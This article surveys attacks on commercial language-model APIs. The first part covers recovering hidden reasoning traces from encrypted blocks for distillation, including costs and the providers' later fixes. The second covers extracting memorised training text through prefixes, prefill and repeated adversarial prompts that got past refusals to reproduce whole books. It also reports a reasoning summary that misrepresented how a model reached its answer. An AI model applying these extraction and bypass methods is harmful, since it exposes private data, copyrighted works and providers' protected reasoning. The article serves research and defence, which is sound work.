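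Green also showed that hidden reasoning leaks a little information even when the encryption has no flaw. The length of a block and the delay before a reply reveal roughly how much a model has reasoned. Green used these signals to infer an eight-bit secret in a test prompt, with ten trials for each bit. This method is far too slow for collecting traces, but the timing signal should be available through most ordinary chat interfaces.

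Green reported both findings. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce them. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might advise developers to be more careful.

Panfilov and colleagues recovered hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models because the servers accepted encrypted blocks outside the conversations that had produced them. They estimated that decoding 10,000 long traces would cost about $720, excluding the cost of generating them.

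They had no original traces to compare with, so they compared the number of tokens in the recovered text with the number of billed reasoning tokens reported by the API. On 120 programming problems per model, the two counts were close for most traces. Text of the right length can still contain wrong words, but invented or shortened traces would be unlikely to match so closely across so many problems.

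Javaheri and colleagues applied a similar check to every trace in their own data. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 99.9% of the recovered traces were within 1% or three tokens of the reported length, whichever was larger. The check was looser for GPT-5 mini because OpenAI reports reasoning tokens in multiples of 64, and 64 tokens is almost a third of a 200-token trace.

The recovered traces also showed that summaries can mislead. In one example, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's work on an AIME geometry problem described a methodical derivation. In the trace, however, the model recognised the problem and stated the correct answer before doing any work. This is a serious defect for a user who relies on the summary to check the model. It may not hurt a distiller, since an expander needs only a sound derivation and the summary may outline one better than the trace does.

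In another experiment, Panfilov and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with a short fragment of text recovered from Claude Opus 4.8. K3's reasoning and visible answer then moved towards Claude's style, and some answers were almost identical to Claude's. They call this analysis exploratory. Any model tends to continue in the style of the text it is given, so the result would be evidence that K3 had learned from Claude only if models that had not learned from Claude shifted much less.

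Before publishing, Panfilov and colleagues told the providers, Microsoft and Hugging Face about the weakness, after which they could no longer reproduce the attacks. The fix was incomplete at first. Javaheri and colleagues found that a variant still worked on Claude and GPT models through a cloud partner's service, and they reported this before submitting their paper. Google had already blocked the attack on Gemini.

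### How much the real traces added

With these recovered traces, Javaheri and colleagues could compare the two attacks on commercial models. They trained the same Llama student either on full traces or on expansions of the summaries and answers that the APIs return. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on full traces had these accuracies on the harder benchmarks:

| Source of the full traces | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
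|---|---|---|
| none, reinforcement learning only | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 21.9% | 17.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 18.6% |

Students trained on the expanded summaries reached similar accuracy. Javaheri and colleagues also ran the summary attack on Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full traces for comparison. They infer from the other models that it would probably work there too.

Control over the context therefore gave the attacker little beyond what readable text already provided. This result may not generalise, partly because the hidden traces were short. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a median of 175 reasoning tokens, and summarising so short a trace loses little. In one printed example, GPT-5 mini's summary contains the whole calculation. According to OpenAI's guide, its models may use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on complex problems, and a summary of a trace that long would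 probably lose much more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned at maximum effort, its median trace grew to 430 tokens and the student improved slightly, for about 2.6 times the API cost.

The student may also have been too small to benefit from better traces. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 19.6% on the harder benchmarks with full traces from GPT-5 mini, 20.7% with Claude's, and 21.5% with those from Qwen, an open 14-billion-parameter teacher. If the student gained nothing from a stronger teacher's full reasoning, the experiment could show little about what is lost when that reasoning is summarized.

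Formatting also affected the results. Students trained on full traces did best when a special marker opened the reasoning section. Without the marker, their average scores fell by 1.5 points for GPT-5 mini and 3.3 for Claude. A difference between real and rebuilt traces could easily be smaller than these drops.

All the tests covered mathematics, and the students that went through both stages had at most 3 billion parameters because computing power was limited. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5 students performed the same whether they had first been distilled on full traces, on expanded summaries or not at all. Two other small base models performed too poorly for a useful test.

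Panfilov and colleagues describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model to rebuild GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning from its visible answers and summaries. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.0% on MATH500 when trained on the rebuilt traces, compared with 68.4% when trained on answers alone. This is some evidence that rebuilt traces can help a larger student even without reinforcement learning, although the experiment had no real traces for comparison.

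Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaves enough information to rebuild approximate traces. Removing that information would hurt honest customers, such as a researcher who asks for a proof and needs all its steps. They see more promise in refusing whole subjects where the risk justifies it, and in detecting distillation by examining many related requests together. Claude Fable 5's block on cybersecurity requests reportedly stopped one attempt to distil its cybersecurity skills. Detection is harder because attackers spread their requests over many accounts.

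### Preserved thinking

Anthropic's main response to attacks that control the context is preserved thinking, which ties each encrypted block to the conversation that produced it. Panfilov and colleagues had proposed such a tie. When a customer sends a block back, the server checks that the system prompt, the tools and all earlier messages are unchanged. Anthropic says distillers had been editing the conversation that preceded a block to make Claude decrypt and print its reasoning.

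Each block also records the one before it. A customer can remove the oldest blocks, but removing one from the middle invalidates every later block. If the check fails, the server returns an error unless the customer has set it to drop the affected blocks and continue.

| Model | Accounts subject to the conversation check | Can only the creating account use the block? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | all | yes |
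| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | those created on or after 31 August 2026 | yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 | those created on or after 31 August 2026 | no |

Anthropic first applied the check to new accounts because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there. When it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, it applied the check to every account using those two models. Customers with older accounts can still edit the context on the other four models.

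Starting with Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, a reasoning block can be used only by the account that created it or by linked accounts within the same organisation. If any other account sends the block, the server silently drops it and answers without that reasoning. This stops distillers from moving collected transcripts to a new account after a ban.

It also protects people who publish their transcripts. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 publicly shared sessions and found sensitive information, such as passwords and personal details, in 4.9% of the sessions. The people who shared the sessions could not have checked for this information because they couldn't read the blocks.

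Anthropic also restricts which models can read a block. No other model can read reasoning from Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, but these two can read blocks from several less capable models. A customer can therefore move a conversation to a stronger model and keep its reasoning, but usually loses it when moving to a weaker one.

These rules create work for developers whose software edits earlier turns for ordinary reasons. A program may put the current time in the system prompt at each request, add a reminder and later delete it, or change the available tools. Each edit invalidates the thinking blocks that follow it. Anthropic thinks the most common problem will be compaction, which means replacing old turns with a summary to shorten a long conversation. If the software keeps recent thinking blocks after the new summary, those blocks fail the check.

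Anthropic offers replacements for most of these edits. Developers can add new instructions as a system message at the end of the conversation, switch tools on and off without changing the original list, and let the server do the compaction. They can also summarise the whole conversation and start again without any old blocks, which needs no changes to their software. Dropping the blocks is the quickest fix, but the model may have to redo its reasoning and use significantly more output tokens. Leaving earlier text unchanged also lets the server reuse more of its stored work, so developers pay less.

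Preserved thinking only partly restricts distillers. A customer can still rewrite earlier turns if no thinking blocks follow the changes, so a distiller who wants Claude to continue a student model's unfinished task can submit the student's turns as history. A customer can also add new messages after an intact block, so Anthropic still relies on refusals and automated detection to stop Claude from revealing the reasoning in its context. Preserved thinking has no effect on attacks that use only summaries and answers.

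### Changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has also restricted the reuse of encrypted reasoning. In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 models could use reasoning from all the earlier OpenAI models they tested. By November, OpenAI's guide said that models could reuse reasoning only within the same family and that the API leaves out incompatible blocks. For example, GPT-5.6 models can share reasoning with one another but not with GPT-5.5. This rule limits which models can read a block, whereas Anthropic's checks also cover the conversation and, on some models, the account.

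In July, every Gemini model that Panfilov and colleagues tested could use reasoning from all the others. The attack had stopped working on Gemini by the September experiments, but neither research team describes what Google changed.

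## Extracting memorised training text

The new checks on encrypted reasoning don't protect text that a model memorised in training. The model's parameters hold that text, so the model might output it in any conversation. An attacker who wants a particular passage gives the model the passage's opening words and lets it continue.

### The standard test

Researchers usually take 100 tokens from a document known to be in the training data and split them in half. They give the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) and check whether it produces the next 50 (the suffix) word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure both in research and in developers' release reports. Fifty tokens are about 38 words, and a model is very unlikely to match that many by chance unless the text is a standard formula.

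A single attempt can fail to extract text that the model has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) shows three replies from Llama 1 30B to the same prefix from *The Great Gatsby*, only one of which reproduces the rest of the sentence exactly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$, as with pass@k. With $p = 0.01$, an attacker has a 63% chance of success in 100 attempts and needs 299 for a 95% chance.

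$p$ is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's 50 tokens, so small changes in certainty about each token compound. The entropies in this table are for the case where a single other token has all the remaining probability.

| Probability of each correct token | Entropy at each position (nats) | Probability of the whole suffix | Average number of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 1.7 |
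| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.077 | 13 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.005 | 194 |

A passage is easy to extract if the model's next-token predictions have very low entropy throughout and the correct token is the most likely one at each position. Low entropy alone isn't enough because the model can also assign high probability to a wrong token. A single unlikely token greatly reduces the probability of the whole suffix. If 49 tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.05, the suffix has a probability of about 0.03.

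These figures are for sampling at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model always takes its most probable token, so it would reproduce even the passage in the last row on the first call. But if the correct token ranks second at any position, no number of calls at temperature 0 will produce the passage.

*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) uses these ranks to set an upper limit on $p$ under any sampling settings. A token ranked $r$-th can't have a probability above $1/r$, because $r-1$ other tokens are at least as likely. If a suffix has 47 top-ranked tokens, two ranked second and one ranked fifth, $p$ is at most 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/20. Reaching the limit would take different settings for every token, which requires already knowing the suffix. Liu and colleagues intend the limit as a worst case for providers to plan against.

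### Why the prefix has to match

Starting the teacher's reply with the generic word "First" helped attackers against antidistillation sampling across thousands of different problems, because the reply only had to begin sensibly. An attacker trying to extract a memorised passage needs one particular continuation, and only a prefix taken from that passage, or very close to its wording, is likely to produce it. Given such a prefix, a model that has memorised the passage will almost certainly continue it, while one that hasn't will match the topic and style but could word the continuation in many ways.

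Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested three open models whose full training data they could search. They prompted each model with the first 50 tokens of training documents and, for comparison, with ordinary sentences that didn't occur in the data. Near-verbatim overlap with training documents was 4 to 57 times higher after the document openings. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of replies to these openings were at least 50 tokens long and copied entirely from training data, compared with at most 0.03% of replies to ordinary sentences.

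An attacker who will accept any memorised text doesn't need a matching prefix. In three of the four combinations of model and training data that Barmina and colleagues tested, the models reproduced about as much text with no prompt as with a matching prefix, or more. Most of this text was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports that pushing a model into a high-entropy state makes it more likely to emit training text. This is compatible with the calculation above, because the high entropy comes before the passage, and entropy can still be low once the passage has begun.

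Longer matching prefixes make extraction more likely to succeed. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) drew about 49,000 random passages from a web crawl and computed the probability of a 32-token suffix after prefixes of three lengths. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability was above about 1 in 9 million. At that threshold, an attacker has an even chance of extracting the suffix after about 6 million calls.

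| Model | 32-token prefix | 64-token prefix | 128-token prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 116 passages | 384 | 659 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 87 | 325 | 582 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 44 | 285 | 571 |

Even with 128 tokens and this generous threshold, only a little over 1% of the passages were extractable. Some of the increase may not be memorisation, because a longer prefix is more likely to already contain the words of the suffix, which the model can then copy. One of the printed examples is a forum post that repeats itself, so its prefix contains the words of the suffix.

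### In the user's message or in the reply

In the training document, the suffix came straight after the prefix. If the customer puts the prefix in the user's message, the chat template follows it with markers that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The model then has a message to answer, and it may decline, comment on the passage or paraphrase it. With prefill, the prefix begins the model's own unfinished reply, so the next token to predict is again the next token of the passage.

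Several experiments show that extraction is harder through the user's message, but none of them isolates the placement:

- Satvaty and colleagues scored the same three models with and without a chat template. When the prefix was in the user's turn and the suffix in the assistant's, measured memorisation fell substantially for every model and prefix length. Their comparison was plain text with no template, not a prefilled reply.
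- Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, gave 500-token prefixes from nine books to Llama 3.1 70B. The base model, which received plain text, closely reproduced passages from several of them, including *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. The instruction-tuned model, which received the prefix in a user's message, recovered almost nothing. Here the model and the placement changed together.
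- Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, used five-word-piece snippets of Wikipedia as prompts in 2023 and 2024. Memorised text made up 0.02% of the output of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and 0.85% of that of a related model without the chat format. The two models also differed in their alignment training.

A model can retain the text despite the low figures. After Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama on 500 passages from other books, it reproduced *Alice* about as well as the base model did. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes a similar change in GPT-4o. Given a plot summary of a passage from a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, the ordinary model wrote its own account of the events, while a fine-tuned version reproduced long stretches of the original.

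No published study appears to have compared the same prefix in a user's message and in a prefilled reply on the same aligned model. The claim that prefill makes memorised text easier to extract therefore rests on the mechanism and on indirect evidence, including another test in which Satvaty and colleagues placed an unrelated document before the prefix. The sets of passages extractable with and without the document overlapped by 64% to 73% with 32-token prefixes and by 91% to 95% with 128-token prefixes. A user's message before a prefilled reply is also unrelated text before the prefix, so it should make little difference when the prefix is long. The markers and the alignment training could still have their own effects.

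The missing experiment would take little compute on an open-weight model and require no sampling. For each passage, a researcher would compute the probability of the suffix three times, with the prefix given as plain text, in the user's message and in the reply. If the suffix is nearly as probable with the prefix in the reply as in plain text, the turn boundary accounts for most of the protection in chat models. If its probability is instead close to that with the prefix in the user's message, alignment training has suppressed the text itself.

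Prefill would not remove a provider's other safeguards. A filter that compares replies with known books works the same way whether the prefix is in the prompt or at the start of the reply. A prefix that matches a book can also expose the attacker, unlike a common word such as "First", which honest customers often use. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a defence that uses the prefix as a signal. It compares how probable the prefix is under the main model and under a second, safer one. A large difference suggests memorised text, and the defence then relies on the safer model most heavily in the first part of the reply, where copying tends to begin.

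### Whole books from commercial models

Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract entire books from four commercial models using only prompts and text output. For each book, they took the first sentence or two, withheld the end of that text, and prompted the model with the rest, asking it to continue exactly as in the original. The attempt passed if an unbroken run of matching words covered at least 60% of the withheld text. They then asked the model to continue, up to hundreds of times, without supplying any more of the book.

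This procedure builds up a matching prefix without using prefill. Each accurate reply becomes part of the conversation, so the model soon has thousands of words of the book in its context. That helps to explain how the procedure can extract a whole novel starting from one sentence.

Ahmed and colleagues looked for runs of words that the book and the output share in the same order, because an exact match would be too strict a test for output of that length. They joined runs separated by at most two words and dropped any under 20 words, then joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words and dropped any under 100. Near-verbatim recall is the number of matching words left, divided by the length of the book. Copied passages in the wrong order don't count, so the measure tends to underestimate how much was copied.

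The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Did it comply with a plain request? | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the continuation stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | yes | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

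Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 continued the text only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards with repeated adversarial prompts. GPT-4.1 almost always took far more attempts than Claude and refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more of its memorised text when they started again from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, so the text extracted before the first refusal was only part of what the model had memorised.

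*Harry Potter* was one of the most successful cases. The researchers tried thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright. They recovered over 94% of each of four books from Claude, including *1984*, but most of the other experiments recovered 10% or less. Extraction failed at the first stage on every model for one romance novel and for the control, a novel from July 2025 that was too recent to be in the training data. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced came to about 3,700 words. GPT-4.1's output for the same book scored zero, although it retold the opening scene with the right characters and events.

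The table's figures can't be used to rank the models because each comes from one run, with settings the researchers tuned to that model. All four models are also now old. The study doesn't show what prefill would have added. A plain request was enough for Gemini and Grok. Prefill might have reduced the number of attempts on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose generation still accepted it, but Ahmed and colleagues didn't report trying it.

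### A better prefix or more calls

An attacker with a limited number of calls can use them all on one prefix or use some to look for a better one. Liu and colleagues compared the options on GPT-2, a small model they had fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. For 200 extractions, they measured how probable the correct 50-token suffix was after different prefixes.

Giving the model all the preceding text worked best, but in most of Liu and colleagues' tests it was only slightly better than giving it just the last 100 tokens. They also tried a program that starts from the original 100-token prefix and rewrites it over 72 steps to draw out more of the target. It used hundreds of times more queries and hardly did better than a prompt with 50 tokens of the original text. They conclude that an attacker with fixed resources would do better to send more queries with a 100-token prefix.

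The success formula shows why. Suppose an attacker has 400 calls and the original prefix gives $p = 0.01$. A search that takes 300 of those calls would double $p$ to 0.02.

| Use of 400 calls | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| all 400 with the original prefix | $1 - 0.99^{400}$ = 98% |
| 300 on the search, 100 with the better prefix | $1 - 0.98^{100}$ = 87% |

The search would be worth running on a much harder passage. With $p = 0.00001$ and 100,000 calls, the same improvement would raise the chance of success from 63% to 86%. But the gain in the GPT-2 experiment was tiny, and the program needs the target text to judge its progress, so someone who doesn't already have the passage can't run it. The result also comes from one small model that had recently been trained on the emails, so a large commercial model might respond differently to a rewritten prefix.

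Other defences can increase the number of calls an attacker needs by far more than a better prefix reduces it. In a test with book text, Liu and colleagues estimated that a worst-case attacker could extract 20% of passages from the base model Llama-3.1-8B, using at most about 4 billion expected calls per passage. The estimate was 0.4% for a version that had been instruction-tuned and further trained against verbatim copying.

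### What the attacker already holds

To extract a chosen passage with a prefix attack, an attacker must already have part of the text. In the standard test, the researcher has all of it. A successful test shows that the model has memorised the passage, but an attacker could learn a secret this way only if they had the beginning and not the end.

Outsiders don't have the first 50 tokens of most private documents, but form letters and automatic emails share their openings, and redacted documents leave everything except the sensitive details. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, tested an attacker with a redacted copy. Diffusion language models can fill gaps anywhere in a text, so they can use the words after a gap as well as those before it. After training two such models on 10,000 Enron emails, Wang and Asokan recovered 2.5 to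 4.5 times as many email addresses and phone numbers with the surrounding text as with a prefix alone. They recovered 40.5% of the email addresses from one model. Prefill on an ordinary model supplies only the words before the gap, but that was enough to recover 35.9% of the addresses from a Llama model of similar size. All these models were trained on the emails five times over, which makes memorisation much more likely than a single pass over a huge training set.

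Extracting a published book matters as evidence that the model contains a copy and will output it. The text isn't secret, the attacker can easily get the prefix, and extraction isn't a sensible way to pirate a novel when it costs $120. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the two American courts that had ruled by January 2026 found that training can be fair use, and both noted that the authors suing had not shown substantial copying in the models' output. A German court had held that both the output and the memorised text inside the model can infringe copyright, and OpenAI was appealing.

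Evidence that a model has memorised a text is stronger when the user supplied less of that text. Getting most of a novel from a one-sentence prompt is much stronger evidence than getting the next 50 tokens from a 50-token prompt. The type of prompt may also matter legally. A plain request to continue a book is closer to ordinary use than an adversarial prompt is, and a court might treat a prefilled passage as something in between.

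A match also has to be long and distinctive to prove that a document was in the training data. Liu and colleagues easily extracted some passages from models that had never trained on them, probably because standard phrases occur in many documents. Ahmed and colleagues avoided most of this problem by counting only passages of at least 100 words.
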